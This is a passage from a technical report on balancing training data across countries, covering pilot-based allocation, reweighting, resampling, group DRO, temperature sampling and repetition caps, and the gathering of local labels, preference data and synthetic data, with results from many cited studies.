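Experimenters have the same problem when they use a pilot to decide how to divide people between a treatment and a control group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) showed that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be worse than an equal split. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation was worse whenever one group's standard deviation was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's.

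*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proposes starting from an equal split and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. The rule replaces each standard deviation in Neyman's formula with the midpoint of its confidence interval. If the intervals are 0.20–0.40 for treatment and 0.10–0.30 for control, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, so treatment gets 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60% of the people. With a very small pilot, both intervals cover every possible value, so the split stays equal. In simulations of a stratified experiment with a pilot of 30, following Neyman's formula directly made the estimate's variance 72% higher than the best possible, while an equal split made it at most 5.6% higher. Yamin's rule was never noticeably worse than an equal split.

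Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3), or roughly 1,200 for a total sample of 40,000. Rolf and colleagues' pilot of 5,000 was much larger and still produced unstable results, probably because estimating how error falls with data is harder than estimating a standard deviation. A team planning country shares should be at least as cautious.

The team can start with shares it would defend without a pilot, such as those from the formula with equal σ and p = 1, and set a minimum for every country. It can then refit the scaling law to many random resamples of the pilot data to see how much the recommended shares vary. Suppose a country's starting share is 20%. If its recommended share ranges from 15% to 60% across the refits, the pilot gives no clear reason to change the starting share. If the range is 30% to 60%, the team can raise the share to 30%.

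Collecting in batches reduces the risk further, because the team never has to predict far ahead. Cai and colleagues propose spending each part of the budget on the group where it should improve the weighted total most, based on the last few measurements. These estimates are noisy, so their method includes some randomness to make one unlucky measurement less likely to exclude a group permanently. A team could keep each batch no larger than its existing dataset, then retrain the model and test every country before choosing the next shares.

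## Reweighting and resampling existing data

A team that can't collect new data can still bring its training set closer to the target shares by reweighting or resampling. At best, these methods help the model make better use of existing samples.

### Importance weights and their cost

An importance weight is a country's target share divided by its share of the data:

w = target share / α

Suppose a dataset has 9,500 samples from country A and 500 from country B, and the target is 50:50. Each sample from A gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each sample from B gets a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10. Each country then contributes half of the loss, as it would in a balanced dataset.

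The cost is higher variance. One sample from B now counts as much as 19 from A, so a few odd or mislabeled posts from B can noticeably change what the model learns. The effective sample size from the previous section measures this cost, and a team can calculate it directly from the weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, which gives 1,900. If losses vary equally in both countries, the weighted average loss is only as precise as one from 1,900 samples split evenly between them. Less ambitious targets cost much less:

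| Target share of B | Weight of a sample from A | Weight of a sample from B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 4 | 6,800 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 10 | 1,900 |

Collecting the right mix of data in the first place is better than reweighting it later. Rolf and colleagues proved that, for a given target mix, the weighted loss varies least when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses. If losses vary equally in every group, the weights should all be equal, so the data should already match the target.

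Weights also magnify errors in the country labels. If an audit wrongly assigns 2% of A's 9,500 posts to B, then 190 of the 690 posts labeled B, or 28%, are really from A. Those 190 posts would then get the extra weight meant for B's posts.

Reweighting also cannot resolve a disagreement about the right label. For the contested posts in "Predicting error from sample counts", setting B's target share slightly above 50% would only move the errors from B to A.

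### Resampling and group DRO

Undersampling leaves out samples from the larger country, and oversampling repeats samples from the smaller one. For a 50:50 target, a team could resample the dataset in three ways:

- **Undersampling:** keep B's 500 samples and draw 500 of A's at random, for a total of 1,000.
- **Oversampling:** keep A's 9,500 samples and draw from B's 500, with repeats, until there are also 9,500. Each of B's samples then appears 19 times on average.
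- **Balanced batches:** leave the dataset as it is, but fill half of each training batch from each country.

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022) warn in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* that undersampling can remove important data. They also describe SMOTE, which creates new samples by blending an existing sample with a similar one. This works for numerical data, but two posts can't be meaningfully averaged, so for text a team would have to blend a model's internal representations of the posts instead.

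Resampling by country doesn't change the mix of labels within each country. Suppose B's 500 posts came from a search for slurs and 60% of them are hateful, compared with 10% of A's. If a team oversamples B, the classifier may learn to associate the names of B's cities with hate. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, therefore treated the ratio between groups and the mix of labels within each group as separate settings, which a team can change one at a time or together.

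Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) doesn't need a target share. Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the highest loss of any group:

minimize max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate each country's average loss with the current model.
2. Increase the weights of the countries with the highest losses and reduce the others.
3. Adjust the model to lower the weighted loss.

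A country's weight falls again once the model improves on it, but stays high if unreliable labels keep its loss high.

### Where these methods helped

Rolf and colleagues compared ordinary training with these methods on five datasets, none grouped by country. In the two image datasets, group DRO lowered the groups' losses more than importance weighting did. For some mixes of the groups, group DRO also lowered the average loss for the whole population. Weighting made little difference in the online student and income datasets, and it raised the loss for the Goodreads book reviews.

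The researchers don't explain the Goodreads result, but their scaling law suggests a reason. The total number of reviews mattered far more than the number from the same genre, so weighting could help only a little and still increased the variance.

In all five datasets, the methods helped most when a group had a very small share of the data, and the benefit shrank as the shares approached the best mix. The comparison slightly favored weighting and group DRO, because the researchers could tune the settings of these two methods for each mix but used a single setting for ordinary training.

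Simple methods often do about as well as group DRO. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested several methods on two image and two text datasets. Each group was a combination of a label and an attribute, such as toxic comments that mention an identity. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent. Regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and the last column shows how many points the average fell when the researchers considered only weakly regularized models.

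| Method | Online comments | Sentence pairs | Average of all four datasets | Drop with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Balanced batches | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Undersampling | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

Group DRO leads only because of its result on the sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Without that dataset, undersampling would be slightly ahead, at 82.2 to 81.3. Undersampling probably worked badly there because the smallest of the six groups had only 1,521 samples, and cutting every group to that size leaves about 4% of the data.

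Undersampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO, which leaves more time to test different settings. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying undersampling first.

That advice may not apply to countries. In these datasets, models failed on the small groups largely because they had learned a misleading shortcut from the large ones, such as treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. Removing samples from the large groups weakens the shortcut. This could help a classifier that flags "Paki" in Pakistani posts because it learned from British posts that the word is an insult. But removing British posts won't teach a classifier a Nigerian insult it has never seen.

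More generally, teams should choose between trained models by their worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 17 points for the four methods in the table. A team with few country labels should therefore use them for its validation set (the data for comparing models) before using any for training.

### Why weights can lose their effect

If a simple classifier can't get every training post right, the weights influence which mistakes it makes. A large neural network can often classify every training post correctly, which leaves no training mistakes for the weights to influence.

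Training usually continues after that point, because the loss still falls as the network's scores become more extreme. For simple linear models, theorists have shown that the boundary between the two labels then moves toward the position with the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the training samples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern in larger networks, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical explanation.

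Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two labels at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship with the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. Removing some training images of one animal did change the results, and weighting the remaining images to compensate didn't undo the change.

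The effect also faded when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to fade. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights should still work in a normal fine-tuning run.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large values inside the network, restored part of the weighting's effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This is awkward because the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting chosen for another purpose. This dependence may also explain why balanced batches and group DRO lost so much accuracy with weak regularization in the table above, while undersampling lost little.

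The problem is probably smaller in pretraining. A language model trains on most of its text only a few times and can't predict every next word, so fitting some text better still means fitting other text worse.

### Power-based sampling for generators

Temperature sampling, the power-based method that developers often use to set language shares, follows this formula:

new share = αᵖ / (the sum of αᵖ over all groups)

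The power p here is unrelated to the p in Rolf and colleagues' law. Papers often give a "temperature" of 1/p instead, so a temperature of 3.33 means a power of 0.3. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists powers of about 0.7 for the language model mBERT and 0.3 for mT5.

The same formula works for countries. Suppose countries A, B and C supply 90%, 9% and 1% of a 1-trillion-token collection, and the training run is also 1 trillion tokens long.

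| Power | A | B | C | Passes through C's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original shares) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 |

With a power of 0.3, C's share rises from 1% to 15%, but only because the model trains on the same 10 billion tokens 15 times.

Lower powers usually help groups with little text at the expense of those with a lot. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.3 improved perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 in a language with little data, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one with a lot.

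*Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which covers languages used in Southeast Asia, calculates that sampling in proportion to the available text would make 94.3% of the training data English.

The text that gets extra weight may also be of lower quality. Chung and colleagues found that only 40% of the documents labeled as Marathi in mC4, a multilingual web corpus, were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest weren't in any language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* found that such noise can offset the benefit of balancing. Going from 25 to 400 languages increased the loss by up to about 0.1 when language shares were raised to the power of 0.3, but left it about the same when the original shares were used.

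The same study suggests that the amount of text in a language matters more than its share. With 100 billion tokens in total, the loss for other languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the data. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens in other languages and added English, English could reach 60% without harming them. If this also holds for countries, a team shouldn't delete a large country's text just to improve the percentages.

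### Repetition and caps

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text from that source begins to rise. Memorization also makes the model more likely to reproduce private information, and the repeated passes use training time that could go to new text.

In mC4, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Chung and colleagues calculated that a run of 1 trillion tokens with a sampling power of 0.3 repeats the smallest languages over 100 times. In a shorter run with strong oversampling, their largest model clearly overfitted the Yoruba text, while the smallest of the three sizes showed no obvious sign of it, so a test on a small model can miss the problem. Repetition may also harm performance in other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times can be as harmful as halving the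 model's size.

UniMax, their alternative, limits the number of passes over each group's data. It starts with the smallest group and gives it an equal share of the training budget. If using that full share would take more passes than the limit allows, the group gets only enough budget to reach the limit, and the rest of its share goes to the larger groups. UniMax then repeats this for the next smallest group.

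With a maximum of four passes, C in the example above gets 40 billion tokens instead of 333 billion. Half of the remaining 960 billion would be 480 billion, but four passes through B's text provide only 360 billion, so A gets the other 600 billion. The final shares are 60%, 36% and 4%. In Chung and colleagues' tests across languages, models trained with UniMax did better than those trained with power-based sampling, including at larger sizes.

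The best maximum number of passes through a small source depends on how much other text the model reads. The common rule of thumb of about four passes comes from experiments that repeated the entire dataset. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on a small source mixed with plentiful text that never repeated. In most experiments, the small source was German and the plentiful one was English. Up to 15–20 passes through the small source gave the best results on German, because the new English text delayed overfitting.

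The number of passes is

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the small source's share of training, D_total is the length of the training run and D_target is the amount of text in the small source. Overfitting began at about the same r whether it came from a high share, a long run or a small source. Larger models started to overfit sooner but still achieved a lower loss.

Later passes are worth less than earlier ones. The researchers model a source's value as

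effective text = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

where r₁ measures how slowly repetition loses its value. With an invented r₁ of 10, four passes are worth about 3.6 passes of new text and 15 are worth 8.5. No number of passes is worth more than 11.

Repeating data 15–20 times isn't a safe default for countries. That range was best for the small source, but the experiments didn't test whether the same mix was also best for English. The largest model had only 805 million parameters, and larger ones may tolerate less repetition.

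Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the filtered data more times. Sedova and colleagues compared training on a small set of web pages from the top 1% by quality score with training on a larger set from the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the small set and 2.33 with the larger one. For a country with little text, a team should therefore check how much its filters remove before repeating what is left.

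### Testing a mixture on a small scale

Developers often test mixtures in short training runs, which can hide the harm from repeating text. In the example above, a full run with a 15% share for C would need 15 passes over C's text, but a trial with one sixteenth of the tokens would use about 9.4 billion tokens of it, less than one pass.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) solve this by shrinking the data along with the training run. For C, the trial would use one sixteenth of its text, or 625 million tokens, so the model would again read it 15 times. They tested this on a 1.17-billion-parameter model, with Wikipedia articles as the small source and web pages as the plentiful one. The estimate of the best share was off by 85 percentage points with an ordinary short trial and by 10 with matched repetition.

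This method has so far been tested on Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts, not countries. The other mixture experiments described here compare languages, subject areas or levels of quality, and *ShapleyLaw* (2026) proposes a scaling law for choosing language mixtures. None of this work compares countries that share a language. The limits on repetition probably apply to countries too, since they depend mainly on how often a model sees the same text. The best power may not be the same for countries, because text from one Spanish-speaking country can help a model with text from another much more than Spanish text can help it with Yoruba.

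### When reweighting moves errors to another group

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that reweighting can narrow the gap between two groups by making results worse for one of them. They tested a common method that gives each combination of group and label its own weight:

w = (group's share × label's share) / share of samples with both

These weights make every label equally common in every group. They differ from the country weights above, which leave the mix of labels within each country unchanged.

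The researchers simulated 3,000 health datasets. In one scenario, 20% of people belonged to group A, where 13.5% had a medical condition, and the rest belonged to group B, where 10% had it. Cases in A got a weight of about 0.79 and cases in B about 1.07. The classifier then flagged fewer people in A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases before reweighting | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Missed cases after reweighting | 36.8% | 38.9% |
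| Change in a population of 10,000 | About 16 more missed | About 17 fewer missed |

The gap narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but 74% of the improvement came from more missed cases in group A, about 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, too little to reveal the extra missed cases. The pattern was similar for all six types of classifier.

Reweighting affects small groups most because it moves each group's predicted risk toward the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points.

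The same could happen with hate speech. If hate really is more common in a small country's posts, weights that make it look equally common everywhere will cause the classifier to miss more of it there. If it only looks more common because the team searched for slurs in that country, the weights may correct that distortion. Ionescu and colleagues make a similar point about illnesses that doctors record less often in some groups. Their simulations assumed correct labels and gave the classifier each person's group, so the size of the effect could differ in real data.

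Several signs suggest this failure:

- The gap between countries narrows while overall accuracy barely changes.
- The classifier flags fewer posts from one country than before.
- That country has a small share of the data and a high share of hateful labels.

To check for it, a team can run the old and new classifiers on the same unweighted test posts and compare each country's missed hate and false positives. If one country's miss rate has risen, the team can divide that rise by the amount the gap narrowed to get the share of the narrowing that came from the rise. In the example, this is 6.1/8.2, or 74%. Using the same posts matters because the changes can be small. With 100 hateful posts from a country, a 6-point rise is only six more missed posts.

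Setting a separate threshold for each country is an alternative that doesn't require retraining. Lamba and colleagues compared several methods, including six resampling strategies, on four real problems, such as predicting which students in El Salvador would drop out of school. Most had moderate success or worked on only some problems. Only methods with separate thresholds consistently removed the gaps in recall, with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

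Adjusting thresholds can also reduce some errors while increasing others. In that study, the total number of people selected for help was fixed, so selecting more people from one group meant selecting fewer from another. A moderation team has no such limit and can lower the threshold for just the country where the classifier misses too many harmful posts. More harmless posts from that country would then be flagged, and the team would need to know where each post comes from.

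## Adding data from missing countries

Reweighting can't teach a model a word or fact that none of the training samples contain. Suppose an insult appears in one of every 1,000 posts from country B, and a team has 500 posts from B. The probability that none of them contains the insult is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Repeating the same posts 19 times doesn't change this probability, but collecting another 2,500 posts lowers it to about 5%.

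The team can add several kinds of data, which teach different things:

| Kind of data | What it teaches | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled local text | Vocabulary, names and facts that people write down | Collection and computing | It is the wrong kind of text, or leaves out what everyone there takes for granted |
| Locally labeled samples | Which label people in the country would choose | Annotators' time | The samples cover only a few topics or search words |
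| Community-written prompts | What people ask, and what a good answer contains | Finding and paying writers | Most prompts could have come from anywhere |
| Preference data | Which of several answers people prefer | Several answers to read per judgment | The answers are all alike, or the annotators are a narrow group |
| Synthetic text | What the generating model and its sources already contain | Human checks | It repeats the generating model's biases |

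### Local text and local labels in Nigeria

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) tested the first two options separately in *NAIJAHATE*. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labeled 35,976 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Each tweet was labeled by three of them.

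| Sample | Tweets | Hateful | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with search words | 1,607 | About a third | Training |
| Suggested by a classifier | 2,405 | 25% | Training |
| Highest-scoring tweets from ten classifiers | 1,965 | 50% | Testing |
| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | Testing |

The researchers' model, NaijaXLM-T, had an average precision of 83% on tweets held back from the training samples, 89% on the highest-scoring tweets and 34% on random tweets. Conventional test sets resemble the first two groups, so scores on them overestimate performance on real Nigerian tweets at least twofold.

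Differences in prevalence alone could produce a drop this large, as with the gaps between countries in HateDay. With 80% recall and a 0.25% false positive rate, precision falls from 99% when 31% of posts are hateful to 34% when 0.16% are. The lower figure is still the one that matters to moderators. To catch 60% of the hate, they would have to review the top-scoring 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, and roughly nine in ten of those would not be hateful. To catch 76%, they would have to review ten times as many tweets.

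The researchers measured the value of unlabeled text by fine-tuning differently pretrained models on the same 4,012 labeled tweets. All but the last model below started from XLM-R, a general multilingual model.

| Pretraining | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|
| XLM-R, no further pretraining | 22.1% |
| XLM-R plus 198 million tweets in many languages | 22.5% |
| XLM-R plus 198 million Nigerian tweets | 33.1% |
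| XLM-R plus 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | 33.7% |
| XLM-R plus news in Nigerian Pidgin | 19.1% |
| BERTweet, trained only on English tweets | 34.0% |

The second and third rows differ only in where the tweets came from, so the Nigerian text accounts for a gain of about 11 points. Using eleven times as many Nigerian tweets added almost nothing more. The Pidgin news didn't help either, probably because news differs from tweets and few of the tweets are in Pidgin.

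BERTweet did as well as NaijaXLM-T without any deliberate collection of Nigerian text. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this is because BERTweet's vocabulary suits social media and its training data may include some Nigerian tweets. A team should therefore test existing models before pretraining its own. But Nigerian pretraining did matter when the models were fine-tuned only on the less varied search-word sample, where NaijaXLM-T was significantly better than BERTweet.

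The choice of labeled data made an even bigger difference. The model pretrained on tweets in many languages scored 22.5% after fine-tuning on the new Nigerian labels, but 0.6% after fine-tuning on posts in US English. One cause was a Hausa greeting that contains a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur. Two older Nigerian datasets gave 1.9% and 3.3%, so labels from the right country aren't enough. One of them covers only hate against Fulani herders, so it does little to help a classifier detect other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. The new labels also had an advantage because the same annotators labeled the test tweets under the same guidelines.

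In the random sample, 94% of hateful tweets contained none of the researchers' search words. To find more varied training examples, they used active learning, in which a classifier's scores help determine what to label next. In each of 25 rounds, they ran the classifier on 100 million tweets, labeled 100 of those it scored highest, and retrained it. Classifiers trained on tweets found this way performed better than those trained on tweets found with search words, when both sets had the same number of tweets and the same mix of labels.

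Annotators earned $12 an hour. If each labeled 200 tweets an hour, the training labels would have cost about $720 and the random test sample about $5,400. Even that sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, too few to reliably rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

Further pretraining has also worked for African languages more broadly. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that further pretraining on a small collection of social media posts and news improved classifiers for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. It warns that a model trained first on text from the task may forget what it learned from that text if it then trains on the broader collection.

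### What local people write down

Prompts from local people aren't always about local life. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) looked for cultural questions in Aya, a community-built multilingual instruction dataset, and kept 27% of the Chinese samples, 18% of the Japanese ones and only 3% of the Arabic ones (457 of 14,210). Many of the others were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. Sahu and colleagues' tagging model had marked 68% of Aya as cultural, but it also counted samples that only mention a local food, holiday or name. A team should therefore read some of the prompts before counting them toward a country's quota.

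People also rarely write about things everyone around them takes for granted. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers who were studying abroad to find posts about culture shock and write questions based on them, which produced 190 to 260 new questions per language. Chinese annotators could immediately answer 96% of the dataset's questions about social norms and all of those about everyday common sense. For these two kinds of question, the best of Google's top ten results averaged less than 3 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for questions about topics such as Chinese foods and places. Collecting more web pages is therefore probably an inefficient way to teach a model such norms.

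### Preference data from many countries

Guo and colleagues also had native speakers rate nine models' answers to each question, then trained four smaller models to favor the highest-rated answer over the lowest-rated one. The dataset covers Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, so only the Chinese and Japanese groups roughly correspond to a country. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10, and its scores closely matched those of native speakers.

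| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

The researchers conclude that preference data helps only models that already have basic knowledge of a culture. Mistral fits this explanation, but Llama doesn't, since it started almost as low as Mistral on Chinese culture and improved more than any other model. The general idea is still plausible, because a preference between two answers contains few new facts. Fine-tuning on written answers from the same dataset wasn't better, and it lowered Gemma's Japanese score from 5.1 to 3.5.

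Preference data also fails if the answers annotators choose between are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which answers to everyday prompts they preferred. Preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all of the 21 language models tested gave answers that leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases.

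PRISM has the same weakness, despite its broad mix of annotators and its answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between PRISM's answers according to a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained models on those choices. The models hardly moved toward those values. They then told one model to write four answers at once that should "represent diverse values". The share of cases with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the new answers beat the original model about 70–90% of the time, up from about half with PRISM's answers. GPT-4o made the choices in both cases, so the improvement came from the new answers.

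The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a comparison took three minutes, it would cost $1.40 to $4.50. At these prices, a team has to choose between covering many countries and collecting many judgments from each. PRISM covers far more countries, but only seven have many comparisons, according to *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which used PRISM to train a separate preference model for each country.

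A dataset can contain many comparisons from a country and still not represent its people. *IndoPref* (2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian, warns that its few annotators come from a narrow part of the population.

### Synthetic text

A language model can generate millions of training samples cheaply, but the result depends on its sources. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, made 9.5 million samples in 13 Indian languages and English. About three quarters were reasoning exercises, which a model translated from English for the Indian languages. For the rest, a model wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia pages in each language, including pages about Indian festivals, food and art. The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on each part:

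| Fine-tuning data | Understanding | Translation and summarization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Reasoning exercises only | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia-based samples only | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 59.2 | 32.7 |

The Wikipedia-based samples produced nearly all the improvement with less than a quarter of the data. But these tests mostly measure language skills, and several of the languages, such as Bengali and Urdu, are also widely spoken outside India.

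The evidence on Indian culture is weaker. GPT-4o compared models' answers to questions from Indian users, and one version trained on the full dataset won 71% of its comparisons. The model trained only on Wikipedia-based samples won 52%, and the one trained only on reasoning exercises won 46%, but the reasoning model had a higher overall rating than the Wikipedia model after accounting for their opponents. GPT-4o is also an unreliable judge here, since it agreed with native speakers on only 45–60% of ratings for qualities such as fluency.

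Human checks are better but expensive. Chitale and colleagues paid $2 per item to have people check about 2,000 items. Checking the whole dataset at that rate would cost $19 million. Checking individual samples also can't reveal what is missing from all of them. The researchers warn that Wikipedia probably covers urban customs better than those of rural or minority communities.

*C-Mining* (2026) warns that when a model generates text without local documents by repeatedly expanding a list of cultural topics, the results tend to drift back toward Western perspectives. Its method finds the starting topics automatically, and the resulting training data raised scores on a hard test of cultural knowledge by 6 points. *The Art of Asking* (2025) rewrote the prompts for each language, which made the answers more natural, but a model trained on those answers can still inherit the generating model's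 errors. The paper recommends that native speakers inspect samples.

### Making existing data easier to find

Sometimes the data already contains information about a country, but the model doesn't use it well. Sahu and colleagues tested two ways to improve this. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the Dolci instruction dataset into 66 languages, producing 3.1 million samples, and tagged each one for cultural content, subject, task, place and language.

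In the first experiment, they fine-tuned an instruction-trained 3.35-billion-parameter model on only the 15% of samples with cultural content. In the second, they trained the base version of the model on all the samples, with and without the tags. They placed the tags between the prompt and the answer, and randomly left many out so that the model wouldn't depend on them.

| Test | Before cultural fine-tuning | Change | Full data without tags | Change with tags |
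|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

The cultural subset had 474,800 samples, but they were translations into dozens of languages, so there were probably only about 7,000 distinct prompts, all originally in English. Training on them added little cultural information, and their lack of mathematics probably made the model worse at math.

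The tags added no new texts, yet they improved the etiquette and stereotype scores considerably, perhaps because they helped the model connect related samples scattered through the data. If so, the problem was partly that the information was hard to find, rather than scarce. The score for everyday facts didn't improve, which makes sense because a tag that marks a prompt as Brazilian adds no facts about Brazil.

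The two experiments don't allow a fair comparison of filtering and tagging, because they started from different versions of the model. The tags also covered subjects, tasks and languages, so the cultural tags may not account for all of the improvement. On stereotypes, the tagged model still scored about 20 points below the model from the first experiment. Tagging is still worth trying before collecting more data, because it takes little effort, as long as the existing data contains the relevant facts.

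### Do locally built models solve the problem?

Many countries are building their own language models, partly in the hope that they will reflect local life better. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones and found that the Indian models did not match Indian values or customs any better. On 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans tend to disagree, none of the Indian models leaned significantly toward Indian opinion, and several leaned toward American opinion.

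Four of the Indian models could be compared with a global model from the same family that they were built on. These are their scores on 46 questions about Indian culture:

| Global model | Indian model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% |

On a separate test of Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35%, compared with 61% for the Mistral model. The tests are small, with one question worth about 2 points on the first and more than 3 on the second, so only the larger drops are informative. Some of the Indian models also started from a version of the global model without instruction training but were compared with the version that had it, so weaker instruction training could explain part of the drop.

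A writing experiment with 115 Indian participants gave similar results. When people wrote about their favorite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions were still generic, such as "spices that tell a story".

Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to the training data. Almost all the Indian models were trained on instructions translated from English, or on very little local text compared with the original pretraining data. This is plausible but untested, since the researchers didn't train a model on more local text.

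Guo and colleagues report a more successful case, the Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral further pretrained and instruction-trained on Japanese text. The smaller versions scored 1.1 to 3.1 points out of 10 higher than the originals on Japanese culture, while preference training added only another 0.1 to 0.4. Some of that gain may come from better Japanese, because the questions were in Japanese. The results still suggest that a locally adapted model can improve if it learns from enough local text.

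*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a model built in Abu Dhabi, on 140 English-language conversations about the Middle East. Its score runs from 0 to 3 and is higher when answers treat the region as uniform, passive or in need of Western explanation. Falcon scored 2.18 and GPT-4 scored 1.73. This doesn't support the idea that building a model in the region is enough to prevent such answers. It also doesn't show that building Falcon there made its answers worse, because Falcon is a small model, and small models tend to give less nuanced answers wherever they are built. Another AI model, Claude, did all the scoring, and Shahid didn't test Falcon in Arabic.

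### Consent, pay and control

People usually have the least say in the data that is cheapest to collect. Tonneau and colleagues collected public tweets under Twitter's terms and replaced the user names before releasing the dataset, but teams collecting data on this scale don't ask each author for permission. Commissioned prompts and preference judgments cost more, but they allow a team to tell contributors how it will use the data, agree on pay and record where they live.

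Agarwal and colleagues propose that local universities and civil society groups manage small collections of prompts and norms. Communities would decide what the collections contain and who may use them, and could refuse access. If a community allows its material to be used for testing but not for training, the team needs another source of training data. It is best to agree on permitted uses before training, because it is difficult to remove the influence of particular texts from a finished model.

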